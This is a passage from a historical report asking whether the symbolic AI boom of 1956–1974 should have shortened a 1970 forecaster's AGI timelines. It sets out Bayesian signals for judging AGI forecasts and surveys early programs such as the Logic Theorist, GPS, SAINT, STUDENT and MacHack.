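# Would a forecaster in 1970 have been right to expect AGI soon? The symbolic AI surge of 1956–1974 judged by the signals now cited for deep learning

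## AI research from 1956 to 1974 and the question asked of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the mid-1950s, when a small group of American mathematicians, engineers and social scientists set out to program computers to reason, learn and use language. The leading approach into the 1980s was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols using human-written rules. By 1970 such programs could prove theorems, play games and carry out orders typed in English. The US Defense Department was paying for several large laboratories, and some of the field's founders expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, which did not happen.

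Today's leading AI systems use a different approach, deep learning, in which a network of simulated neurons adjusts a vast number of internal values until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Because deep learning has improved rapidly, many people argue that AI has entered a new period, and that the slow decades before it are no longer much help in estimating how far off human-level AI is. Someone in 1970 could have made the same argument about symbolic AI, so we can use that period to test it.

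### Programs that work on symbols

The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, describes the symbolic approach as one in which computers manipulate symbols, step by step, according to coded rules of logic. A very small case shows what this involves. Suppose a program holds two facts:

- IN(KEY, BOX)
- IN(BOX, DRAWER)

It also holds one rule, which is to add IN(x, z) if IN(x, y) and IN(y, z) are both stored. The program compares the two conditions with its stored facts and finds that they match when x is KEY, y is BOX and z is DRAWER, so it adds IN(KEY, DRAWER). It can now answer yes when asked whether the key is in the drawer, although nobody typed that fact in.

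The procedure doesn't depend on what a key is, and its steps stay the same if A, B and C replace the three words. That was a large part of the appeal, since one procedure could in principle handle geometry, chess or English sentences, provided someone wrote down the facts and the rules. But adequate rules were hard to write. Given IN(ANNA, CHOIR) and IN(CHOIR, CHURCH), the same program will conclude that Anna is in the church, even when she is at home with a cold. A person has to notice the error and write a better rule.

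Harder problems need long chains of such steps, and at each step the program has to choose which rule to apply. The founders knew that trying every possibility would be too slow. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first successful programs, used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually find a good step quickly but sometimes miss it.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave a reason to expect symbolic AI to lead to a mind. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they suggested that much of human thought may consist of "manipulating words according to rules of reasoning". If so, a computer is already the right kind of machine, and what remains is to find the rules. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the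 major obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines available.

Their agenda also included simulated neurons, but the symbolic approach gained most of the prestige. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI researchers, and according to Haigh all four favoured symbols over neural networks.

### From the Dartmouth workshop to the Lighthill report

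In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop for ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make a significant advance that summer on at least one of a list of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improving machines. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. Historians usually date the field of AI from this workshop.

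According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, McCarthy and Minsky set up their AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In 1962 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opened an office for information processing. ARPA money turned a handful of small projects into large laboratories at MIT, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and, after McCarthy moved there in 1963, at Stanford. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) followed in 1966. For the first ten to fifteen years, the laboratories could work more or less as if they had no duty to produce anything the military could use.

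Machine translation research suffered a public setback in November 1966, when ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) appeared. ALPAC was a scientific committee that the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored to judge the field's progress. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". A team at Georgetown University still needed editors after eight years of work, and the edited translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation. ALPAC also invited readers to compare recent machine output with sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The older sentences read better because the demonstrators had used simple or selected text, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". American funding for machine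 translation research largely ended soon afterwards.

Around 1970, two projects became the standard examples of what the field could do. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, took typed English instructions about a simulated table of toy blocks. Shakey, a wheeled robot at SRI, planned its own routes around a few rooms.

The terms of American funding were changing by then. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which, according to the National Research Council, limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use for the military. Haigh instead gives 1973 as the date of the law that stopped ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. A forecaster at the end of 1970 could have known of this restriction only if the earlier date is right.

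In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The survey prompted the US Defense Department to set up its own panel, and ARPA, now renamed DARPA, moved money from robotics to work with a stated military purpose. Popular accounts date a "first AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, from 1974, though Haigh denies that there was one.

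### AGI, timelines and the outside view

Some of the founders were forecasting what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Texts of the period use the terms "human-level" or "adult human" intelligence. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson 2021), a forecasting study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds the condition that the software must cost no more than a person doing the same work. It also counts a collection of narrower programs as AGI if together they cover all the tasks. A program that could only win at chess or prove theorems would not meet this definition, however impressive it was.

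A forecaster's timelines are her probabilities for when AGI will arrive. Suppose that in 1970 she gives it a 10 per cent chance by 2000 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. If she then reads about SHRDLU and raises the first figure to 15 per cent, she has shortened her timelines, meaning that she has moved probability to earlier dates. Her prior is the probability she held before taking that evidence into account, here 10 per cent. Timelines can shorten by a little or a lot, so she may still think AGI by 2000 is unlikely after shortening hers.

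One way to choose a prior is to take the outside view and judge the chance of success by how often similar undertakings have succeeded, setting aside the details of the case. Davidson illustrates this with a person who goes into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but she hears nothing about particular programs. She bases her probabilities on this information and on what she knows of other ambitious technologies. Someone with more information can then adjust her estimates.

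The weak point of an outside view is the choice of which cases count as similar. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, observe that people rarely justify this choice beyond its general plausibility. They find an implicit outside view in the Dartmouth proposal. The men who wrote it had often gotten useful results by building simple models of complicated problems, and they saw intelligence as another such problem. AGI seemed close when compared with problems they had already solved, but a comparison with other grand technological ambitions would have given a more cautious answer.

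### Where the count of failures begins

Past failures are evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way. Forecasters express this with the idea of a regime, a period in which the yearly chance of reaching AGI differs lastingly from what it was before. Davidson dates the start of a regime so that earlier failures are very weak evidence about the chance of later success. He usually chooses 1956. The research group Epoch AI explains in its guide to his model that the years from then to 2021 count as 65 failed attempts, while the absence of AGI before 1956 hardly counts because nobody was seriously trying.

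In one of Davidson's examples, someone starts by thinking that a year of research has a 1 in 100 chance of producing AGI. After fifty years without success, she should think the task is harder than she first supposed, and in the version of the model that Davidson prefers, her estimate for the next year falls to 1 in 150. After a hundred failed years, it falls to 1 in 200. But if she decides after the fiftieth year that a new regime has begun, she restarts the count of failed years and returns to 1 in 100.

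How much this matters depends on how hopeful she was to begin with. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036, as it looked in 2021, for several starting dates:

| Chance held at the outset for one year of research | Count starts in 1956 | Count starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The person in the lower row never expected AGI within a human lifetime, so six decades without it barely surprised her, and ignoring those decades doesn't change her estimate at this precision. Ignoring them adds about three percentage points to the estimate of the more hopeful person in the upper row.

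The table also shows a gap in the popular argument about deep learning. Restarting the count only restores the probability that earlier failures had removed. To argue that AGI is now more likely in any given year than a reasonable person would have thought at the outset, one also needs evidence that deep learning is better suited to the task.

A forecaster in 1970 who saw the period since Dartmouth as a new regime would have started counting failures to build AGI in 1956 and left out those of earlier centuries. Davidson mentions 1650 as another possible start, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Leaving out the years from 1650 to 1956 needs little justification. A forecaster today who restarts the count with deep learning needs a better reason, because doing so leaves out decades in which well-funded laboratories tried to build AGI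 and did not succeed.

### The question, and two ways to get it wrong

If quick progress, growing money and confident experts now justify shorter timelines, did they justify them in 1970?

The question is whether the evidence a forecaster had in 1970 was more likely if AGI was near than if it was far off. If a burst of new programs was equally likely in both cases, it should not have changed her forecast. Whether AGI arrived on time is a separate question. A forecaster who raised her probability of AGI by 2000 from 5 to 10 per cent still thought it would probably not come, so its absence does not show that she was wrong to raise it.

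The question is hard to ask fairly now that everyone knows what happened, so Armstrong and colleagues try to read the Dartmouth proposal with only the knowledge of 1955. They find its confidence understandable. Computers were already doing mathematical work that only highly skilled people had been able to do, and there was no particular reason to suspect that reading English would be much harder. They also find objections that a careful reader could have raised at the time. Early successes might have come on the easiest parts of the problem. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Neither objection was decisive in 1955, but a forecaster in 1970 had fifteen more years of results to go on.

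People use symbolic AI to warn against two opposite mistakes. One is to treat every boom as the start of a new period to which earlier failures don't apply. New programs, new money and bold forecasts accompany a boom whether or not it leads to AGI, so a forecaster who sets aside the earlier record each time they appear can never learn from failure.

The other mistake is to dismiss a real change because an earlier boom failed. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports encountering the view that because AI has been overhyped repeatedly, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. This is an outside view based on few cases. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and he thinks the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about narrow commercial programs rather than human-level machines. If he is right, there was only one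 great surge of expectation about AGI before deep learning. A forecaster cannot tell from one failure whether such surges generally fail or only that method did.

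## Which signals to look for, and what a forecaster in 1970 could know

A forecaster with only one failed surge to study can still compare the evidence that accompanied symbolic AI with the evidence that has accompanied deep learning. To compare them fairly, she needs to choose the signals, and a pass mark for each, before she looks at the results.

This report uses eight signals. Three are common in arguments that deep learning has changed the outlook: a quick succession of new capabilities, fast growth in money and computing power, and confident expert predictions. The other five, which are harder to satisfy, are a measured trend, one method that works on many tasks, tests that the builders did not choose, progress that beats earlier forecasts, and paid use outside the laboratory.

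### How far one signal should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to AGI being near. It is the probability of seeing the signal if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is not near.

Suppose a forecaster in 1970 gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2000. She thinks a burst of impressive new programs would appear in 80 per cent of cases where AGI is that close and in 40 per cent of cases where it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. In 1,000 such cases, AGI is near in 100, and 80 of those have a burst. It is far off in the other 900, and 360 of those have a burst. AGI is therefore near in 80 of the 440 cases with a burst, so seeing one should raise her forecast from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

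With a ratio of 1, her forecast would stay at 10 per cent, so the figure of 40 per cent matters a great deal. It is easy to neglect because someone who has just watched a remarkable program doesn't usually ask how many she would have seen anyway.

A missing signal is also evidence. On the same figures, 20 near cases and 540 far ones have no burst, so if she sees none, she should lower her forecast to a little under 4 per cent.

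The forecaster also has to be careful when she combines signals. A funder impressed by a striking program may pay for more research, and the money may make the researchers more confident. All three common signals would be present, but the program would have led to the other two. If each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying them to get 8 would count much of the same evidence three times.

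### The three common signals

New capabilities often come quickly in a young field, because researchers can start with the easiest problems. A forecaster in 1970 could have seen this in machine translation, where little had come of the promising 1954 demonstration. She might also have known about perceptrons, early networks of simulated neurons that many researchers took up in the early 1960s. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) called that work "a serious deflection". Their verdict looks less secure today, because they favoured a rival approach and deep learning descends from the one they dismissed. In 1970, though, theirs was an informed opinion that a burst of activity had led nowhere.

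Growth in computing power is also weak evidence of a new regime, since businesses and governments were buying faster computers for reasons that had little to do with AI. Research funding can grow because of hope as well as results. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook's account of the AI industry growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, during the boom in narrow commercial programs. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known this, but we can use it to judge how much weight to give funding growth.

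More resources can also justify shorter timelines without a new regime, because they allow more attempts. When Davidson counts researcher-years instead of calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent.

Confident predictions are hard to interpret because people who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence, and he suggests that doubters may have written less about the question. If so, a reader in 1970 would have found confident predictions even if most researchers were doubtful.

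### Five signals that are harder to satisfy

A measured trend comes from testing successive systems on the same scale for years. It lets a forecaster check whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To be useful evidence about AGI, the trend has to cover many kinds of task. Rising scores on one kind of task are common and prove little about AGI, since chess programs improved for decades without becoming able to do anything else.

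One signal is whether a single method works on many tasks. A field could produce successes for decades by writing a new program for each problem, without getting closer to AGI. Building one system that can take on a new kind of problem without being rewritten is harder, so this signal probably has a higher likelihood ratio than a count of successes. It isn't proof, since a general method can stop improving well short of human ability.

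Tests chosen by outsiders matter because builders who plan their own demonstration can avoid whatever the program does badly. But a narrow program can still pass an outsider's test in its own field, as a chess program does when it beats a stranger, so here too the forecaster needs tests in several fields.

In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, argued that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their forecasts are usually "far too conservative". If he was right, progress will beat forecasts in any fast-growing technology, with or without a new regime, and beaten forecasts are weaker evidence of unexpectedly fast progress than they seem. Missed forecasts would then be more informative, because forecasts usually err in the other direction.

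Customers with no interest in AI research will normally stop paying for a product that doesn't work, but they may still pay for one that is very narrow. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to configure orders for its computers, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. R1 was a commercial success but nothing like AGI, so this kind of paid use earns only a partial mark.

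The same marks apply to 1970 and to 2026. The numbers in them are judgements, and a stricter person could reasonably ask for more.

| Signal | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick succession of new capabilities | Within ten years, programs first do tasks in at least three unlike fields | They do so in one or two fields | Programs only improve at tasks they already did |
| Growth in money and computing power | Both grow at least tenfold in ten years | Only one does | Neither does |
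| Confident expert predictions | At least three leading researchers predict in print that AGI will arrive within thirty years | One or two do, or the dates are vague | None does |
| Measured trend | Scores on one scale rise for at least five years across many kinds of task | Scores rise on one kind of task | Nobody repeats the measurement, or scores stay flat |
| One method serving many tasks | One system takes on unlike tasks and nobody rewrites it for each | Builders reuse parts but rework the system for each task | Builders write each program from scratch |
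| Tests not chosen by the builders | Outsiders choose tasks in many fields and the system does most of them | It does most of the tasks that outsiders choose in one narrow field | Builders choose the tasks, or the system fails those that outsiders choose |
| Earlier forecasts beaten and not missed | Most dated forecasts that have come due came true early | Results are mixed | Most came true late or not at all |
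| Paid use outside the laboratory | Customers with no stake in research pay for many kinds of work | They pay for one narrow kind | Only research funders pay |

### The evidence available on 31 December 1970

The forecaster can use only evidence available by 31 December 1970. This cutoff includes SHRDLU and Shakey but excludes the best-known judgements on the period.

The cut-off excludes a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey of this kind, so the forecaster has to judge expert opinion from what individuals wrote. The cut-off also excludes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, but this matters less because Dreyfus had already made his case in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. MIT AI Lab's *Bibliography* (1970) lists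 a reply, a January 1968 memo by Seymour Papert accusing Dreyfus of "a budget of fallacies".

The Lighthill report came well after 1970. Lighthill (1972) dates his survey to July 1972 in *Artificial Intelligence*, and McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* gives 1973 as the year of publication. Dreyfus and Lighthill were both hostile to the field's claims, so choosing 1970 somewhat favours the optimists. A forecaster in 1972 would have had more reason for doubt.

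SHRDLU is a borderline case. Winograd (1970) described the program in his doctoral thesis for MIT's mathematics department, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program*. He submitted it on 24 August 1970, according to a library note on the revised version, Winograd (1971). In December, Minsky and Papert still called the thesis "forthcoming", though their proposal to ARPA included a long sample dialogue from a draft dated 4 July.

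Outsiders could not order the revised version, dated February 1971, until the following year. *Project MAC Progress Report VIII* (Licklider and Fredkin, 1971), the annual report of an MIT computing laboratory, lists it as available from a government information service and, for government contractors, from a Defense Department document centre. So before the cut-off, Winograd's colleagues could have read drafts, and ARPA officials could have read the dialogue in the proposal. Most other people would have known of SHRDLU only secondhand, if at all.

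This means we have to decide who the forecaster is. Muehlhauser imagines an analyst working for a major funder such as ARPA, which is a sensible choice because she could have seen the proposal and had time to study the field. He guesses that after fewer than 15 hours of reading, and conversations mostly with optimists, he might well have been swept up in the excitement. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have grown more sceptical. But he made this guess in 2016, and he admits he can never know how the arguments would have struck him without hindsight.

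The analyst also could not have read the main studies showing how poorly experts do at long-range forecasting, such as Philip Tetlock's 2005 book. Governments took long-range forecasting more seriously than they do now, and RAND had recently developed the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questions in several rounds and see one another's answers. She therefore had less reason than we do to discount a confident expert.

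Later recollections don't count as evidence here, even when they concern the 1960s. *AI prediction case study 1* says that people misremember their failed predictions as having been right, and recommends relying on what they wrote at the time. Minsky later recalled having agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest version Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. The rule also excludes recollections that would help the sceptics, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 claim that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

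Some of the evidence available before the cut-off is unreliable. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine printed a very confident prediction that it attributed to Minsky, who denied having made it. The forecaster could have read the article, but a careful one would have checked the quotation with Minsky before relying on it.

### Choosing the signals with hindsight

Anyone choosing signals in 2026 already knows a lot about deep learning, and could pick signals that deep learning shows and symbolic AI lacked. One check is whether anyone wanted the same evidence by 1970.

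People had asked for practical use and generality. In 1963 Shannon described most AI work as "experimental with little practical application". He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, partly because problems "of any generality" were so difficult to program. In 1966 ALPAC, the committee on machine translation, compared the costs of machine and human translation. Minsky and Papert were much more hopeful about AI, but they too told ARPA that they wanted systems that wouldn't need rebuilding whenever a problem changed slightly.

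A forecaster in 1970 could also check old forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, so anyone could see in 1967 whether he was right. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied by asking "how long do we have to wait?" Without a date, nobody could score Minsky's forecast.

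Some people objected early on to tests chosen by the builders. ALPAC, for example, complained about the text used in the 1954 translation demonstration. Minsky and Papert attached a warning to the SHRDLU dialogue that it showed the program's strengths in a particular situation, and that the program would do less well if the operator changed the subject. Expecting a forecaster in 1970 to demand a secret set of test problems like those now used for AI systems would be anachronistic, so the pass mark requires only that outsiders choose the tasks.

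The measured trend is harder to defend as a signal that a forecaster in 1970 could have looked for. In the 1961 discussion, Minsky claimed that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude more difficult than it had two or three years earlier, but he gave no scale of difficulty. ALPAC's comparison of old and recent translations was closer to a measurement, although it covered only one kind of task. In neither case did anyone ask for a common scale across many kinds of task over many years, and in that form the signal remains anachronistic. If nobody was trying to measure such a trend, the absence of a measured trend was about as likely whether AGI was near or far off. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the missing trend should hardly change the forecast for 1970.

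This check doesn't fully rule out hindsight. People asked for many different things before 1970, and someone could still have picked out the demands that suit deep learning. A list based on Minsky and Papert's proposal could have looked quite different. They contrasted a "power" theory, in which progress comes from faster computers and better search methods, with a "knowledge" theory, in which it comes from better ways of expressing and organising what people know. They admitted the contrast was a caricature, but put their own effort into knowledge.

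A forecaster who followed them might have left computing power off her list and added explicit, well-organised knowledge. Deep learning would do badly on that signal, because a neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that people can't easily interpret. The five further signals are a defensible choice, but nobody wrote them down as a list in 1970, so if deep learning passes them, that is weaker evidence than if someone had.

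### Judging a forecast that failed

Even with the right evidence, it's easy to judge the forecaster by what happened next. This is outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision or forecast by its result instead of by the reasoning and information behind it.

The absence of AGI in 2000 counts heavily against a confident prediction that it would arrive by then, but hardly at all against a modest shortening of timelines. The likelihood ratio shows how large the difference is. A forecaster who gave AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2000 gave its absence a 90 per cent chance, while one who gave AGI 20 per cent gave its absence 80 per cent. The ratio in favour of the more cautious forecaster is 90 to 80, or 1.125. A third forecaster who was 90 per cent sure of AGI gave its absence only a 10 per cent chance, so the ratio against him, compared with the first forecaster, is 9.

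Outcome bias can also make a sceptic's weak argument look sound if progress later turns out to be slow, as it did after 1961. That year the librarian Mortimer Taube based his argument against machine intelligence partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem should stop a machine from being intelligent when it doesn't stop a human brain.

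## What the programs could do: theorem provers, game players, SHRDLU and Shakey

Four of the eight signals depend on what the programs could do: the pace of new capabilities, a measured trend, one method serving many tasks, and tests that outsiders chose. To judge them, the forecaster needed to know how each program worked, what problems it was given and how much a person had done beforehand, as well as what it achieved. She could find much of this in the builders' theses and technical reports.

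### Theorem proving, and a rival that did it faster

In June 1956 Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw, a programmer at RAND, described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. If the statement didn't match an axiom or an earlier theorem, the program looked for a known result of the form "if A, then B" in which B matched the statement, and then tried to prove A. Each attempt could produce several new problems, so the program had to search a growing tree of possible proofs.

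The Logic Theorist's builders tested it on the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory, though the builders knew one theorem was beyond its methods and suspected the same of another. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it also found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85.

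In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same job that never had to guess. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, explains the procedure. The program finds the leftmost logical connective in a statement and applies the one rule that removes it, and it repeats this until only letters are left. Theorem 2.45, for example, states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang writes such statements with an arrow, meaning that if everything to its left is true, at least one thing to its right is true:

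1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

Removing a "not" moves whatever it applies to to the other side of the arrow, which gives the second and third lines. Removing the "or" leaves P and Q as separate items. P is now on both sides of the arrow, so the last line must be true, and so must the first. Every step makes the statement simpler, so the program always finishes.

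| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's first program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang had a faster computer, an IBM 704, but its speed can hardly explain a 240-fold difference on theorem 2.45. He remarked that nobody needs a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with the knife. They had dismissed automatic procedures partly because one they examined would have needed thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked an especially inefficient procedure.

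A forecaster could take this as good news, since machines were better at logic than the Logic Theorist had suggested. But it also weakened the evidence that the Logic Theorist had seemed to provide. Its 52 theorems looked like a test of mathematical talent because people find them hard, but a routine procedure could prove them all. Wang was surprised that the more advanced theorems in *Principia*'s chapters on pure logic also belonged to a class that a fairly simple procedure could handle. His unfinished program proved about 85 per cent of them in about an hour.

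Wang had less success with a program meant to pick out notable theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and kept about 1,000, but far too many of those were trivial. In July 1960, The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that one of his machines had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after he had spent seven hours coding them. He called the results "slight so far, but better than I expected".

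### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon were more interested in how people solve problems than in proving theorems quickly. They thought a program could use the same methods in many fields, and in the late 1950s they built the General Problem Solver (GPS) to test the idea.

GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPS detects that the largest disc is on the wrong peg but can't move it while others lie on top, so it makes moving the others its new goal.

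Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, describes a more practical use. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how an investment trust officer chose shares and wrote a program that followed the principles of GPS. In several tests, it predicted the officer's choices, down to the number of shares, with what Burck calls "astonishing accuracy".

By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run GPS on eleven kinds of problem, including simple integrals, a river-crossing puzzle and the parsing of short sentences. It was arguably the most general program of the period. But the problems were small, and for each kind a person had to list the possible situations and actions and tell the program which differences mattered. That preparation may be the hardest part of solving a new problem.

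### Calculus

Integrating an expression means finding another whose derivative is the original. Unlike differentiation, integration has no short list of rules that always works, so students learn a collection of techniques and try whichever looks promising.

James Slagle's program SAINT, which he wrote for his doctorate at MIT in 1961, worked in much the same way. It broke a problem into simpler ones, tried the simplest first and went back to another if it got stuck. *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* reports that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's final examinations in first-year calculus, taking an average of two minutes each. Slagle rated it about as capable as a good college freshman.

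Six years later Joel Moses, also a doctoral student at MIT, modelled his program on an expert instead of a student. *Symbolic Integration* (Moses, 1967) describes the program, SIN, which tries to identify the type of problem before choosing a method. Its first stage looks for expressions in which one part is the derivative of another, apart from a constant factor. In xe^(x²), for example, the derivative of x² is 2x and the expression contains an x, so the integral is ½e^(x²). This method solved half the problems that Slagle had given SAINT, and SIN's later stages put more effort into the rest.

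SIN also had mathematical tools that SAINT lacked. SAINT had no general method for integrating ratios of polynomials, so it often had to search for a route that avoided them. Programmers at the MITRE Corporation had written a package for such ratios in 1964, and Moses built it into SIN. He also added a procedure that could show that some integrals, such as that of e^(x²), can't be written in terms of the usual functions.

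SAINT solved 84 of the 86 problems in its test set, and SIN solved all 86. Moses also wrote a purely algorithmic integration program that solved all but two of the problems SAINT had solved. As in logic, a program that started with better mathematics needed much less trial and error.

### Word problems and picture puzzles

Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT, written for another MIT thesis, solved algebra problems stated in English. The chapter *STUDENT* in the textbook *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming* gives an example: if the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements, how many customers does he get?

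STUDENT splits the problem into short sentences. It treats "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown quantity and turns words such as "twice" and "square" into arithmetic. If c stands for customers and a for advertisements, the result is:

- c = 2 × (0.2 × a)²
- a = 45

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and the answer is 162. The text uses both "the number of advertisements he runs" and "the number of advertisements", so the program has to assume that they are the same quantity. It tells the user when it makes such assumptions. If it has too few equations, it can also look up stored facts, such as that distance equals speed multiplied by time.

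Bobrow (1964) explains in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* that he chose algebra because he knew equations were a good way to store the information and methods for solving them already existed. Under his modest definition, a program understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on them. By that definition, STUDENT understood Tom's problem without knowing what a customer is, and it would have found the same answer if the problem had used different nouns.

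Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY worked on the picture puzzles found in intelligence tests, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of five possible answers. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) gives an example in which figure A shows a dot above a triangle with a small rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a dot above a closed shape with a Z inside it.

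The program first breaks each figure into parts and works out how they are related (the rectangle is inside the triangle, for example). It then compares parts in different figures to see whether turning, resizing or reflecting one would produce the other. It uses these descriptions to form rules that change A into B, such as "remove the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one". It loosens each rule just enough that it also turns C into one of the answers, then chooses the rule that keeps the most detail. Here the answer is the figure with the Z to the left of the closed shape.

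Evans typed in descriptions of the lines and curves instead of having ANALOGY process the pictures, although he thought a fairly simple program could have produced the descriptions from a scanner. The puzzles came from human intelligence tests, whose instructions suggested finding the rule that changes A into B, applying it to C and looking for the result among the answers. Moses later found that this simpler method worked on almost all the problems Evans had used, so a program did not need to compare rules for all five answers to solve them.

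### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position. One routine stored positions from earlier games and how they had turned out, and another adjusted how the program scored new positions. By 1964, according to Burck, it consistently beat Samuel, which was strong evidence that a program could do better than its programmer.

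That year a group at SRI listed checkers "in championship style" among the tasks that machines had mastered or soon would be able to. Two years later Samuel's program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Its ability to beat Samuel had been a poor guide to how it would do against the best players.

Chess programs were further behind. Burck reported in 1964 that none could play much better than an "advanced novice", and Samuel thought nobody had yet put enough time into the problem. Richard Greenblatt began writing MacHack at MIT in late 1966 and entered it in ordinary tournaments in Massachusetts in early 1967. Its first rating was a little over 1,200, and within a few months it had passed 1,400, the level of a respectable amateur but far below the 2,200 of a chess master. It lost most of its early tournament games, which it played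 against strangers who had no reason to go easy on it.

### A general rule of logic and a specialist in chemistry

The logician John Alan Robinson wanted a method of proof that would work in any subject. His *Gamma I* (1961) described a general theorem-proving program for the IBM 704. In 1965 he published a rule called resolution, which replaced the many rules of earlier logical systems with one.

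In the example of the key in the drawer, the program holds the facts IN(KEY, BOX) and IN(BOX, DRAWER), and has to prove IN(KEY, DRAWER). It begins by assuming the opposite, that the key is not in the drawer. It also holds the general rule, rewritten as "either x is not in y, or y is not in z, or x is in z."

The last part of this rule conflicts with the assumption when x is KEY and z is DRAWER. Removing that part leaves "either the key is not in y, or y is not in the drawer". The key is in the box, so the first option is false when y is BOX, which leaves "the box is not in the drawer". That contradicts the other stored fact, so the assumption was false and the key is in the drawer.

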